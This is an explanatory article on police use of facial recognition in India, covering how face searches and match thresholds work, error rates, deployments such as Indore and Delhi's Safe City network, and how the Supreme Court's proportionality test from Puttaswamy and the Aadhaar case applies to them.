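# Oversight of AI tools used by police in India under proportionality review

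## How police face matching works and who controls the police in India

Police forces in India use facial recognition and other artificial intelligence (AI) tools to identify suspects, watch crowds and search case records. Parliament has passed no law specifically on facial recognition, so two general checks apply instead. The first is the proportionality test, which courts use to decide whether the state may limit a fundamental right. The Supreme Court applied it to privacy in 2017. The second is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (the DPDP Act), India's general data protection law. *Explained*, The News Minute's guide to Delhi's police cameras, described the Act's exemptions for government agencies as broad. Whether these checks provide workable oversight depends partly on how the tools operate, how often they err and which government is responsible for them.

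### A face search, step by step

A facial recognition system is software that turns a face image into numbers and compares them with stored faces. In the first step, detection, the software finds each face in a photograph or video frame, locates points such as the eyes, and rotates and scales the face to a standard position. Errors can occur even at this stage. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, reports a test of the search software behind the UK's Police National Database. The testers intervened manually on 28 images whose first results looked odd. In some, the software had found no eyes, and in others it had matched a small face in the background.

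The software then converts the face into a template, a list of numbers representing it. Developers train the neural network that does this on many photographs, until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The system compares the new template with every template on a watchlist, the set of stored faces that the police want to search. Each comparison produces a similarity score, commonly a measure of the angle between the two lists. The score is not the probability that the two faces belong to the same person, and its scale differs between products, so a score of 0.8 from one company's algorithm cannot be compared directly with 0.8 from another's.

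The police can set a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. If they set none, every search returns the closest faces on the list, even when the person is not on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) calls a search without a threshold "investigation" and a search with one "identification".

An officer should then compare the pictures. In Britain, more than one officer typically reviews the candidates from a search of recorded images, according to the National Physical Laboratory. This comparison is hard because the software has picked the most similar faces from thousands, so a wrong candidate will often look much like the person in the picture.

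The face check that unlocks a phone is one-to-one verification, in which a person claims an identity and the software makes a single comparison. In one-to-many identification, which police use, the software compares one face against everyone on the watchlist. NIST (2019) tests the two separately, and a good verification result does not carry over to identification, because every extra face on the list is another chance of a false match.

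Police also run face searches at different times. In live use, cameras scan people as they pass. In retrospective use, police search recorded images afterwards. Police in Bengaluru, for example, match stills from crime-scene CCTV against photographs in the city's crime records, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in Delhi. A National Physical Laboratory study (2023) for London's Metropolitan Police adds a third use, "operator initiated", in which an officer photographs someone and runs the search on the spot.

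### False matches, missed matches and the threshold

A false positive is a match with the wrong person, and a false negative is a failure to find someone who is on the list. Raising the match threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Tech Policy Press' *The Landscape of Facial Recognition Technologies in India* treats this trade-off as inherent in the technology.

In the British test of 2025, testers ran 3,513 searches for people whose pictures were in a database of about 180,000 images, and 3,914 searches for people whose pictures were not. The false positive identification rate is the share of the second group for whom the system still returned a match.

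| Threshold | Listed people missed | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Lowering the match threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds seven more listed people in every hundred, but it also falsely matches about one unlisted person in 37. Lowering it further to 0.70 finds less than one more listed person in a hundred and falsely matches a third of all unlisted people.

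British police have faced this choice. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that police chiefs raised the threshold on the national database after a warning about bias in September 2024. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of lost leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. The two percentages do not separate lost true matches from lost false ones, so they cannot show how much the higher setting hindered investigations. They do show how strongly search results depend on the threshold, which the police can change without telling anyone outside the police.

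The chance of a false match also grows with the size of the watchlist. Suppose each comparison between two strangers has a small chance *p* of passing the threshold, and comparisons are independent. A search of *N* stored faces then gives at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to *N* × *p* while that product is small. The 0.2% rate at threshold 0.85, with 180,000 images, implies a *p* of roughly one in 90 million. At the same *p*, a list of 3,200 faces would produce a false match for about one passer-by in 28,000, and a list of a million faces for about one in 90. Real comparisons are not independent and other products perform differently, so at most the proportions between these rates are reliable.

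*Banned in Europe, Scanning Faces in India*, published by The Reporters' Collective in July 2026, gives two figures for India's railways from an Indian business partner of Herta Security, a Spanish supplier of the software. The partner described a watchlist of around one million people and a single camera that could scan 10,000 people in five minutes at the busiest station. If the software falsely matched one person in 90, that camera would raise about 110 wrong alerts in those five minutes. No police post could check them all, so the operator would have to raise the match threshold and would miss more of the people on the list.

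Live cameras also capture worse pictures. The British testers used sharp, well-framed photographs, most of them taken from the front. The test of face recognition in video that NIST set up in 2024 included cameras mounted high above people and subjects who never look towards the lens, conditions a camera on a pole would face in a station concourse or bazaar.

Error rates also differ between groups of people. At a threshold of 0.80, the National Physical Laboratory measured false positives for 4.0% of Asian subjects, a category that included people of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi background, against 0.04% of White subjects. For Black women the rate was 9.9%. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false positives in every group, and with them the measured disparity, while the software still found 97.9% of the listed Asian subjects. But only a third of the pictures in the British database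 showed Asian people, and false candidates mostly came from the same group as the person searched. An Indian watchlist, made up almost wholly of Indian faces, could well produce more false matches than the British test did.

### How far the use has spread

In November 2026 the police in Indore, a large city in the central state of Madhya Pradesh, began procuring live cameras for eight to ten busy places, including malls, bus stands and the Rajwada area. They aim to have the cameras working by the end of December. Baba reported in *Caught In A Second! Indore Police To Deploy AI Cameras* that the watchlist holds over 3,200 suspects and habitual offenders, with their photographs, phone numbers, addresses and criminal records. The offences range from murder to pickpocketing. A match will alert the police to the person's location. Investigators also plan to search past data after a serious crime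 to see which listed people were nearby, which requires the police to keep a record of where those people have been.

The case for the Indore cameras rests on trials at a religious procession, an India–West Indies cricket match and other events, where the system identified four people on the list. A deputy commissioner of police called the trials successful. The four matches show that the system can find someone, but without knowing how many faces it scanned and how many alerts were false, nobody can work out how often it is wrong.

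Other forces are building on a larger scale:

- Eastern Railway announced in 2025 that 540 facial recognition systems were running at 143 stations, out of 392 planned. At Howrah station in Kolkata, about 100 live cameras compare passengers with wanted offenders, suspects and missing people, as The Reporters' Collective found.
- Mumbai is adding 15,000 cameras with facial recognition and other video analysis to the more than 10,000 it has, according to ThePrint's *Mumbai to get 15,000 AI-powered CCTV cameras* (2026). In May an official expected the rollout to start that month. By November the contractor was due to introduce the AI features by February 2027, in the account of Hindustan Times' *Mumbai CCTV network to get AI upgrade with facial recognition* (2026).
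- Police in the southern state of Telangana launched phone apps in October 2026 that search more than 980,000 photographs in about 15 seconds. MK, in *Telangana DGP launches CID portal, jail-release tracker and face-recognition app*, listed suspects, missing people and unidentified bodies among the intended subjects.

There is no reliable national count of facial recognition systems. The figure usually given, 170, comes from the Internet Freedom Foundation's Panoptic tracker, *Facial Recognition Systems in India*, which labelled all 170 "installed" in June 2026. Two years earlier, Biometric Update's *India has 170 facial recognition systems, but only a handful are operational* (2024) gave the same total but reported only 20 in operation, with most of the rest still in tendering, procurement or installation. Police and armed forces accounted for about a fifth of the total; the remainder included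 transport, schools and energy companies.

The total therefore looks out of date. It overstates what was running in 2024 and probably understates what is running now. Eastern Railway alone claims 540 "systems", though it is evidently counting in a different unit. The Mumbai project's budget of Rs 2,140 crore (21.4 billion rupees) exceeds the Rs 1,513 crore that the tracker records for all of India, although that budget also pays for cameras and much else besides face matching.

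### Which government answers for the police

India's Constitution puts police and public order on the State List, the subjects left to the states rather than to the Union (the national government). Each state has its own force under a director general, and the state's home department and legislature are responsible for it. The Indore cameras are therefore a matter for Madhya Pradesh, and the Maharashtra government approved the money for Mumbai's. No national authority routinely approves such purchases.

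Delhi is an exception. It has an elected government and assembly, but Article 239AA of the Constitution excludes police and public order from the assembly's powers, and Delhi Police come under the Union home ministry. When a member of Parliament's upper house asked about facial recognition in Delhi in 2025, the ministry replied, The News Minute reported. Delhi voters who object to the cameras therefore have to take the matter up with the national government.

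The State List assigns police to the states, but the Union also has some control over policing. Parliament shares power over criminal procedure with the states, so it can pass laws that bind state police in how they investigate. The Union also pays for equipment. After a gang rape in Delhi in 2012, it set up the Nirbhaya Fund for women's safety. Official data from February 2024 showed roughly half of the fund's spending going to surveillance and policing, according to The Reporters' Collective. At railway stations, a state's railway police and the Union's Railway Protection Force work on the same platforms.

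The Union also influences policing through records. The National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB), an office of the home ministry, compiles the national crime statistics and runs the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS). Police stations use this network to record first information reports (the documents that open a criminal case), arrests and charge sheets, and forces can use it to look up records from other states. Police can also connect other tools to CCTNS, though it is not itself a facial recognition system. Telangana, for instance, has linked it to prison records so that local stations receive a text message when a prisoner is released.

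State officers enter the data, and its quality varies with their diligence. In June 2026 Telangana's police chief directed officers to fully update CCTNS, photo databases and case details, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Hyderabad* (2026). If a watchlist draws on records like these, an old photograph or an unrecorded acquittal can do harm even when the face matching is accurate, because the system can correctly recognise a person who should no longer be on the list. Little is known outside the police forces about which databases feed which facial recognition systems.

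### How a challenge reaches the courts

Anyone who thinks the police have breached a fundamental right can petition the Supreme Court directly under Article 32 of the Constitution, or a High Court under Article 226. The High Courts sit in the states and can also deal with other unlawful acts by public bodies. Both can issue writs, which are binding orders that make an authority perform a duty, stop an action, cancel a decision or release a prisoner. The Supreme Court's rulings on the law bind every other court in India, while a High Court's rulings bind the lower courts in its own territory.

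Since around 1980, Indian courts have accepted public interest petitions, which people can bring on behalf of the public without being victims themselves. This is close to a necessity for face searches, because a person whom a camera scans without a match has no way to learn of it. Both the High Court and Supreme Court routes were in use in 2026. A former student leader brought a public interest petition in the Delhi High Court over police filming of protesters, and Delhi Police filed an affidavit in the Supreme Court about facial recognition at student protests, as Jain (2026) describes in *Facial Recognition Tool Only Captures Persons Having Criminal Records At Protests*.

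Courts decide petitions of this kind largely on affidavits, which are sworn written statements. The judges seldom hear witnesses and have no laboratory to test an algorithm. Unless they order an outside inquiry, they learn about a threshold, a watchlist or an error rate from the police's affidavits and from what the petitioner has found beforehand, often through requests under the Right to Information Act 2005 (RTI requests). The Internet Freedom Foundation has filed 118 RTI requests for its tracker. In reply to questions about a system ordered in 2017, the Bengaluru police stated that they had not carried out a privacy impact assessment, a feasibility study or any other assessment of the system's quality.

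## The Supreme Court's proportionality test for invasions of privacy

The Supreme Court's present test replaced its 1962 ruling on police surveillance of a man named Kharak Singh. In 1941, police in what is now the northern state of Uttar Pradesh charged Singh with dacoity (robbery by a gang), then released him for lack of evidence. They still opened a "history sheet" on him, a file kept on criminals under surveillance. Police regulations let officers picket a suspect's house, visit him at night, ask about his income and habits, and report his movements. The court struck down the night visits but allowed officers to keep watch on his movements because, in the majority's view, the Constitution guaranteed no right to privacy.

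That view lasted until a dispute over Aadhaar, the national identity number that the Union government links to fingerprints and iris scans. K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, petitioned against the scheme in 2012. At the time, the scheme rested on an executive order of January 2009, as Justice Ashok Bhushan recounted in a later Supreme Court opinion. The government replied that Indians had no fundamental right to privacy, citing Kharak Singh's case and an older one about search warrants. Benches of six and eight judges had decided those cases, and a smaller bench may not disregard a larger one, so nine judges sat to settle the point. In August 2017 all nine held that privacy is a fundamental right.

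Justice D.Y. Chandrachud wrote the lead opinion in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.), and Anr. v. Union of India and Ors* (2017). He found the right to privacy mainly in Article 21 of the Constitution, which protects life and personal liberty. He wrote that people do not lose their privacy merely by being in a public place, because privacy attaches to the person and not to the place. But he accepted that the privacy they can legitimately expect varies between private and public settings.

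This qualification lets the police argue that the proportionality test does not apply to face scanning in public. Everyone on a railway platform can see a passenger's face, and the majority in the Aadhaar case later held that Article 21 protects only matters in which people have a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to India Legal's *Aadhaar verdict*. *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (A.A. Rahim, 2026), a member of Parliament's pending challenge to face scanning at a Delhi protest, argues that privacy also covers biometric data drawn from features that people show in public. Justice Chandrachud's opinion gives a good reason to agree, because he observed that data mining can create new facts about people that they never disclosed to anyone. The software can attach a name, a criminal record, and a time and place to a face that a passer-by would only see.

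### Three, four or five steps

Justice Chandrachud set three conditions for an invasion of privacy: legality, a legitimate aim and proportionality.

Legality requires a law that justifies the intrusion. This condition comes from Article 21, which lets the state take away life or personal liberty only by a "procedure established by law". In 1978, in a case about the government impounding Maneka Gandhi's passport without giving reasons, the court added that the procedure must be fair, just and reasonable. A statute that authorises an oppressive procedure therefore violates Article 21 even though Parliament passed it.

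The requirement of a legitimate aim is based on Article 14, which guarantees against arbitrary state action. Judges should ask whether the aim is plainly arbitrary, without second-guessing the legislature's choice. Justice Chandrachud counted preventing and investigating crime among the state's legitimate aims, so the police will seldom fail this part of the test. He also wrote that the state must not use the data it collects without authorisation for extraneous purposes. That limit is directly relevant to function creep, the use of a system or its data beyond the purpose that justified it.

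His opinion defines proportionality in two ways. In one passage, it means that the nature and quality of the intrusion must not be disproportionate to the law's purpose. In the conclusions, it means a rational connection between the law's aims and its means of achieving them. A rational connection is much easier to show. A camera that finds one wanted man in a crowd of 50,000 has a rational connection to catching criminals, regardless of how it affects the other 49,999 people.

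In a separate Supreme Court of India opinion, Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul listed four conditions that an invasion of privacy must meet. The law must sanction it, it must be "necessary in a democratic society" for a legitimate aim, it must be proportionate to the need for it, and there must be procedural guarantees against abuse. Kaul did not devise this wording himself, as Justice Rohinton Nariman, another of the nine judges, recorded the same four elements as an argument that the senior advocate Kapil Sibal had put to the court.

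Justice Kaul did not explain the guarantees in his list, but other passages suggest what he meant. He wrote that a criminal cannot erase his past, but that nobody should be "profiled to the nth extent" for all to see. A right to be forgotten, if India recognised it, would in his view let people remove data that is incorrect or no longer necessary or relevant. That would help someone whose photograph stays on a watchlist after an acquittal. But Justice Kaul attached exceptions that a police force would surely invoke, including one for tasks in the public interest.

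In 2018 five judges decided the challenge to Aadhaar itself. Justice A.K. Sikri wrote for three of them, and his Supreme Court of India opinion restated legality, legitimate aim and proportionality as the requirements for limiting privacy. He then divided proportionality into four stages, which Scroll.in traced to his own 2016 judgment in a case about a private medical college. *Modern Dental College*, as lawyers call that case, drew in turn on the work of Aharon Barak, a former chief justice of Israel. The stages are:

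- legitimate goal: the measure must have a proper purpose;
- suitability: it must be a suitable means of furthering that purpose;
- necessity: there must be no less restrictive alternative that is equally effective;
- balancing: the measure must not affect the holder of the right disproportionately.

The three versions overlap as follows.

| Step | Lead opinion, 2017 | Justice Kaul, 2017 | Aadhaar majority, 2018 |
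|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | Yes | Yes | Yes, outside the four stages |
| Legitimate aim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suitability | Yes, as a rational connection | Not separate | Yes |
| Necessity | Not separate | Yes, "in a democratic society" | Yes |
| Balancing | Yes, in one of two wordings | Yes | Yes |
| Procedural safeguards | Through the fair procedure in Article 21 | Yes | Not separate |

Writers who refer to a four-part test may mean either Justice Kaul's list, which includes legality and safeguards and treats proportionality as a single requirement, or Justice Sikri's stages, which include neither legality nor safeguards. *Surveillance without statute*, a column on facial recognition by the law graduate Akshat Singh in Bar & Bench, follows Justice Kaul, whereas the Supreme Court of India's headnote to the Aadhaar judgment lists Justice Sikri's stages. Adding legality before Justice Sikri's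 four stages gives a five-part test, and adding safeguards would make six.

### Which version binds

Later courts must follow only what a majority of the bench agreed on. *An Analysis of Puttaswamy* (Bhandari, Kak and colleagues, 2017) noted that Justice Chandrachud wrote for four of the nine judges and the other five wrote separately. All nine recognised the right to privacy, but no single opinion on its limits has majority support. Seminar's *The privacy judgement(s)* therefore advised readers to work out those limits from all the opinions together.

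The Aadhaar judgment removed much of the doubt about which test applies. A majority of three of the five judges adopted the conditions in Justice Chandrachud's opinion and applied the four stages of proportionality. A High Court hearing a case about police cameras should therefore first ask whether a law authorises them, and then work through goal, suitability, necessity and balancing.

Justice Kaul's separate requirement of safeguards has weaker formal authority, but this matters little to a challenger because Justice Chandrachud also wrote that a law limiting privacy must lay down a fair procedure and must itself be subject to constitutional safeguards. A lawyer can therefore argue that the lack of any rule on who may search a face database, or how long the police keep the results, fails the legality requirement under Article 21.

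It is less clear which safeguards the Constitution requires. In Puttaswamy, Justice Chandrachud described nine privacy principles, including notice, that a government expert group had proposed in 2012. He then left the design of data protection to a new committee under a retired judge, B.N. Srikrishna. The principles show what a fair procedure might contain, but the court did not order the police to follow them. Rahim therefore overstates the ruling by treating prior notice as a principle that the court endorsed.

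### One test, two results in the Aadhaar case

The Aadhaar majority upheld most of the scheme, while Justice Chandrachud, now in dissent, would have struck it down. Bar & Bench's *Proportionality Test for Aadhaar* compares the two lines of reasoning, which differ mainly on necessity.

Justice Sikri accepted the goal as legitimate. The Supreme Court had itself complained for years that food rations and other benefits failed to reach the people entitled to them, and he found that biometric identification had a rational connection with fixing this. On necessity, he accepted that there were many other ways to identify a person, but held that no less intrusive measure could achieve the same purpose, because very poor and illiterate people often could not get a passport or a tax card and because there had been fraud in the past.

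At the balancing stage, he weighed the privacy of welfare recipients against their right to a decent life, which the benefits supported. The system might fail to recognise some people and so deny them food, but he did not think that possibility justified abandoning it. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Aadhaar Verdict* noted that the majority considered the practical consequences of abandoning the system. That consideration favours any system already running when the case is heard, as police cameras usually are.

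Justice Chandrachud accepted that keeping benefits for the people entitled to them was a legitimate state aim. In a passage on benefits for students, however, he held that the state could achieve this aim by less intrusive means and had not shown that those means would fail. He also objected that Aadhaar treated every citizen as a "potential criminal", since the state collected identity data without a reasonable belief that the person was committing fraud. The same objection applies more strongly to live facial recognition, which checks every passer-by against a list of suspects.

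The majority inferred from a history of fraud that no less intrusive measure would work, while the dissent required the state to prove it. Justice Sikri explained why a passport could not replace Aadhaar for people who did not have one, but he did not show that people who already had other papers needed to give their fingerprints.

### How strict necessity is

Justice Sikri had a more demanding method to hand. He considered an approach by David Bilchitz, a law professor in Johannesburg, which runs in this order:

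1. List the possible alternatives to the government's measure.
2. Ask of each whether it would achieve the aim in a "real and substantial manner", even if not to the same extent.
3. Work out how far each would intrude on the right.
4. Judge overall whether one of the alternatives is preferable.

Bilchitz's method differs from asking for an alternative that is "equally effective". Suppose live cameras at a bus stand find ten listed suspects a month and officers carrying photographs would find eight. Under the "equally effective" wording, the cameras pass the necessity stage at once because the officers would find fewer suspects. Under Bilchitz's method, finding eight out of ten may well achieve the aim substantially, and the court would have to compare the two suspects the officers would miss with the scanning of everyone who catches a bus.

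The Aadhaar majority cited both formulas, and police lawyers will prefer "equally effective". Even that wording places some constraint on the police if judges insist on figures. For instance, a court cannot tell from the four matches in the Indore trials whether officers at the gates with the same photographs would have done as well.

The majority applied the test more strictly to parts of the scheme. It struck down some provisions of the Aadhaar Act and, as Rahim reads the judgment, held excessive and open-ended retention of personal data to be disproportionate. Limits on retention may be more useful in challenging police systems than the necessity stage, because a court can compare a retention period with its purpose without deciding whether the cameras catch criminals. A force that has set no retention period would struggle to justify keeping the data.

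### Who has to prove what

Justice Chandrachud's 2017 opinion favours the state on the burden of proof. He wrote that courts presume a law is constitutional because the legislature best understands what society needs, and that the person challenging the law must establish the breach. He also said that judges should not substitute their own opinion for that of the bodies that make and enforce the law, and that they are cautious in social and economic policy, where they lack expertise.

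Most of this reasoning assumes a statute, where Parliament or a state assembly has debated the measure and set its limits, and courts have reason to respect that judgment. If a police commissioner has bought the software without a statute, courts have no legislative judgment to respect. The challenger should then need to show only that the system intrudes on privacy, and the police should have to produce a law and a justification.

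Justice Subba Rao took this position in his 1962 dissent in Kharak Singh's case, which Justice Chandrachud quoted at length. He wrote that the state had to satisfy the court that a law existed and that it imposed only a reasonable restriction. On this point, the Aadhaar dissent seems the better guide for police cameras too. Only the police know how many faces the system scanned, how many alerts were wrong and which other methods they tried, so requiring petitioners to prove these things would defeat most petitions at the outset.

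### The test in surveillance cases

Two older rulings on police surveillance still matter because they address whom the police may watch and who approves it. *Malak Singh v. State of Punjab and Haryana* (1981) concerned a police surveillance register, an early paper form of watchlist. Rahim reads the ruling as allowing the police to watch only habitual or potential offenders, with recorded grounds for suspecting each one, and to do so discreetly and with safeguards against abuse. Scanning everyone with a live camera is hard to reconcile with these limits.

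The case gives less support for requiring police to notify the people they watch. The judges did not require the police to hear people before putting them on the register, reasoning that a warning would defeat the surveillance. A force can use the same argument to keep a facial recognition watchlist secret, but that does not excuse it from recording why each person is on the list, since the court expected grounds that a judge could examine later.

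*People's Union for Civil Liberties v. Union of India* (1997), or PUCL, dealt with phone tapping. The Telegraph Act of 1885 allowed the government to intercept messages but set no procedure for doing so fairly. The court left the power in place and wrote the procedure itself. A home secretary, the top civil servant in a home ministry, normally had to order each interception. Orders lapsed after two months unless renewed, and a committee of officials reviewed them. The court declined to require a judge's approval in advance.

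PUCL is therefore an awkward precedent for both sides in a facial recognition case. It shows that the court can impose rules on secret surveillance when the legislature has not. But the reviewers it chose were officials of the same government that ordered the taps, and nobody outside that government could easily check whether they refused any.

Rahim also relies on *District Registrar and Collector v. Canara Bank*, a case about official access to documents held by banks. He reads it as barring "roving" inquiries into personal data without reliable information or reasonable cause, and as holding that people keep their right to privacy in records held by others. That reasoning would cover photographs taken for one official purpose and later loaded into a face database.

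In October 2019, the Bombay High Court applied Puttaswamy in *Vinit Kumar v. Central Bureau of Investigation* to three orders for tapping a businessman's phone in a bribery inquiry. The Telegraph Act permits interception only in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety. The judges found neither, quashed the orders and directed the destruction of the recordings. They could do so because the statute set conditions and they had signed orders to check against them. When police run a facial recognition search without a written order, a court has much less to examine.

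Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor, brought the next important case after the government cut off the internet in Jammu and Kashmir in 2019. In January 2020 the Supreme Court held that before imposing a restriction, the authorities must consider whether it is appropriate, necessary and the least restrictive option available. The court required them to publish their orders and ruled out suspending the internet indefinitely. It told the authorities to review their existing orders but did not restore the connection.

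Rahim draws on the ruling to argue that the police should have assessed the effect on privacy before using facial recognition. The principle applies well here, since officers who considered less intrusive methods in advance should have a document showing that they did. However, the remedy in the ruling shows that petitioners can win the argument about necessity and still have the same authority decide what happens next.

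### Whether an executive order counts as law

Facial recognition directly raises the issue of legality, because no statute has been written for police use of it. Justice Chandrachud did not define "law" in the passages that set out the test, but he referred to the means that "the legislature" adopts and to the legislature's value judgment, which suggests that he had statutes in mind. Justice Kaul's phrase "sanctioned by law" is looser.

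Governments can point to three other sources of authority:

- an executive order or a police standing order, which is an instruction from the government or a police chief to officers;
- a general police power or duty, such as the duty to prevent crime;
- a court direction from another case. Singh mentions a Delhi High Court order on tracing missing children that has served as cover for much wider use.

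An executive order is a weak legal basis for invading privacy. In Kharak Singh's case, the state had detailed police regulations, but Justice Subba Rao still wrote that "admittedly there is no such law". The Aadhaar judgment does not support relying on an executive order either. The scheme began under one, but Parliament had passed the Aadhaar Act by 2018, and the majority relied on that Act when it found the requirement of legality satisfied.

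The government's best textual argument is that Article 13 of the Constitution defines "law" to include orders and notifications that have the force of law. However, the purpose of that definition is to let courts strike down such instruments when they violate fundamental rights. An order that a statute authorises may well qualify as law under Article 21 too. But an internal instruction on how constables should use an app binds the constables without giving them any new power over the public.

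General police powers are a harder case because a statute does exist. Police have always compared faces with photographs, and a government can argue that software only does this faster. It can add that Parliament did not have to pass a new law for ordinary cameras or radios, and need not pass one each time a force buys new equipment. Singh expects the state to rely on existing powers in this way, and answers that the Puttaswamy test requires legislation.

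His answer is incomplete, since a police act is legislation. Justice Chandrachud's conclusions supply a better one, because they require a law that "stipulates a procedure" and require that procedure to be fair. A general duty to prevent crime does not specify whose photographs may go on the list, who authorises a search, what score counts as a match or when the police must delete the results. That duty may permit an officer to look for a wanted man at a station, but it is a poor basis for scanning everyone who passes through.

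The state could also cite PUCL to argue that a court can fill the gaps itself, as the Supreme Court did for phone tapping. The comparison is imperfect because the legislature had already authorised the government to intercept messages in 1885 and named the occasions for it, so the court was adding limits to an existing power. With facial recognition, judges would have to create the power as well as its limits. They might still do so temporarily if the alternative were to shut down systems that find missing children. The police would then gain legal authority without ever having had to seek it from a legislature.

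### Deference on the facts

Critics of the test doubt that its wording matters much when judges accept the state's account of the facts. The Aadhaar majority is a good example, because it took only a few sentences to go from past fraud to the absence of any alternative. This deference has a long history. In *State of Madras v. V.G. Row*, which Justice Chandrachud quoted in Puttaswamy, Chief Justice Patanjali Sastri said that judges deciding whether a restriction is reasonable should weigh factors including how urgent the evil is and how disproportionate the remedy is. He then called for self-restraint, because the people's elected representatives had considered the restriction reasonable.

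This tendency is probably stronger in policing cases. A judge who orders the police to turn cameras off may fear blame for the next crime, while the harm to the thousands of people the cameras scanned is diffuse and mostly invisible. Evidence by affidavit adds to the problem because the police choose which successes to describe.

Defenders of the test reply that it at least makes the state justify its surveillance. Under the 1962 ruling, the police could watch a man's movements without explaining why, because the court recognised no right to privacy. Now they must state on oath what law permits the surveillance, what it is for, and why milder methods would not work. The Bombay court's ruling on phone tapping shows that courts can reject a weak explanation. Singh would go further and have judges require proof that ordinary policing based on suspicion has failed before a force installs cameras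 across a city.

The result of the test depends largely on whether judges ask for documents or accept general statements. Under Justice Chandrachud's approach in the Aadhaar case, the Bengaluru police's admission that they never assessed their system should nearly decide the necessity stage against them. A court that followed the majority could still uphold the system based on the city's crime figures.

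## Delhi Police's facial recognition system and the evidence on its accuracy

Delhi Police say their authority to use facial recognition comes from a court case about a missing girl. Sadhan Haldar's daughter was 13 when she disappeared in July 2014. He petitioned the Delhi High Court in May 2017, and the judges used his case to examine how the police look for missing children in general. Detectives had sent teams to other cities and offered a reward, but had not found her when the court issued its order in *Sadhan Haldar Versus The State NCT of Delhi & Ors* (2018) in November of that year.

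The Delhi High Court had taken an interest in photo-matching software before Haldar filed his petition. In February 2017, it asked about progress on a system that could match a lost child's photograph with a database, according to Manupatra's *Delhi HC Slams Police Over Missing Children* (2017). The Union government later replied that a state computing centre was developing one, but gave no completion date. Bachpan Bachao Andolan, a children's rights charity, then offered software from a company called Vision Box, free for a year if the police used it only to trace missing children. The Union's child development ministry objected to technical drawbacks. Deccan Herald reported that the judges said software which "substantially serves the purpose" would do, and told the police to start a trial by 20 February. Marda (2020), in *View*, dated the court's direction to January 2018.

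Within two years the police were using facial recognition on crowds. Marda cited newspaper reports from December 2019 that they had used it to identify "habitual protestors". There were similar reports that they had used it to keep people who might raise slogans out of a rally by the prime minister. According to a later account in The News Minute, an Indian Express investigation that year found that the police were searching three sets of photographs. The first covered more than 150,000 history-sheeters, and the second covered 2,000 terror suspects. The third, labelled "rabble-rousers and miscreants", came from footage of protests.

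In January 2020 the Internet Freedom Foundation asked the police what legal framework they had relied on to acquire the technology, and they named Haldar's case. In the same letter, they said they used it to match similar faces for police investigation, according to Project Panoptic's *Delhi Police*. Using a system justified by a missing-child case for police investigation is function creep. The November 2018 order does not support the legal basis they claimed either, because it never mentions facial recognition. It deals with the investigation into the girl's disappearance, the number of children missing in Delhi, and a police standing order that listed 25 steps for finding a missing person without a deadline for any of them.

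A direction to use a tool for one purpose does not forbid other uses, but the police would need another legal basis for them.

### The Safe City network

Delhi Police rely on their own order, dated 9 June 2022, which authorises facial recognition to identify "suspected individuals or known criminals". The Union home ministry cited the order in Parliament in 2025 when a member asked about the Safe City project, a Union-funded camera and analytics scheme for Delhi. *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project* (Niyogi, 2025) put the project's cost at around Rs 798 crore (about 8 billion rupees). A police order is an executive instruction, so it is a weak basis for meeting the requirement of legality.

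Its wording is also broader than what the police told the public that same year. In a 2022 RTI reply, which Rahim attached to his petition, they said they generally restricted face searches to missing persons, heinous cases and identifying dead bodies. Between September and November 2024, police in North Delhi used the system to arrest at least 70 people accused of theft and snatching.

The pilot covered the North and North West districts. Five officers ran it, two in a command room and three in a minibus that patrolled crime-prone areas with four cameras on its roof. When the software matched a passer-by with someone on the watchlist, it alerted the local police, who went to check the person's identity.

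The network has since grown much larger. At the February 2026 launch of its latest phase, the police said that 2,100 AI-enabled cameras were working. They planned 10,000 in the first phase, on top of more than 15,000 older cameras already connected. In October, *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* (McConvey, 2026) reported plans for riot vans equipped with AI and a network of facial recognition cameras. In November, the police prepared security measures for the India International Trade Fair that included nearly 1,000 CCTV cameras and facial recognition, according to *AI-powered facial recognition cameras, 5,000 personnel to secure Delhi trade fair* (Rawat, 2026).

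At the end of September, the Union cabinet approved a Rs 1,789.52 crore project that is due to add another 2,500 AI cameras to Delhi's roads for traffic management, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi roads to get 2,500 AI cameras* (2026). It is not clear whether the cameras will be used for facial recognition.

Official accounts of the watchlist's size do not agree. The News Minute collected figures of over 20,000, around 300,000 and approximately 350,000 records, all from 2025 or later. At the same match threshold, a list of 350,000 faces would produce about 17 times as many false matches as a list of 20,000.

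### What the 2% and 1% figures measured

Neither of the accuracy figures that critics often cite for the Delhi system, 2% in 2018 and below 1% in 2019, was an accuracy rate in any standard sense. The two figures also measured different things, so they do not show that accuracy fell.

The first figure comes from a hearing in August 2018. A man had asked the High Court to find his sister, one of eight women still missing after a raid on an illegal placement agency that supplied bonded labour. The judges suggested using facial recognition. Rahul Mehra, counsel for Delhi Police, replied, "The software is not good. There is only two per cent match." NDTV's *2 Percent Accuracy In Delhi Police Facial Recognition Software, Court Told* (2018) reported this as an accuracy rate, but Mehra did not say what the figure measured. He may have meant that the software found a candidate for two in every hundred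 missing people, that two in every hundred candidates proved correct, or even that the best candidate had a similarity score of 2%.

The Delhi High Court returned to the software in January 2019, according to Manupatra's *Delhi High Court Slams City Police Over Facial Recognition Software* (2019). By then the police had told the court that the software had not helped solve a single case of a missing child. The police had traced 14,756 of the 19,916 children who had gone missing in Delhi over three years, leaving 5,160 untraced. India TV reported that the court called the software's lack of results "most unacceptable".

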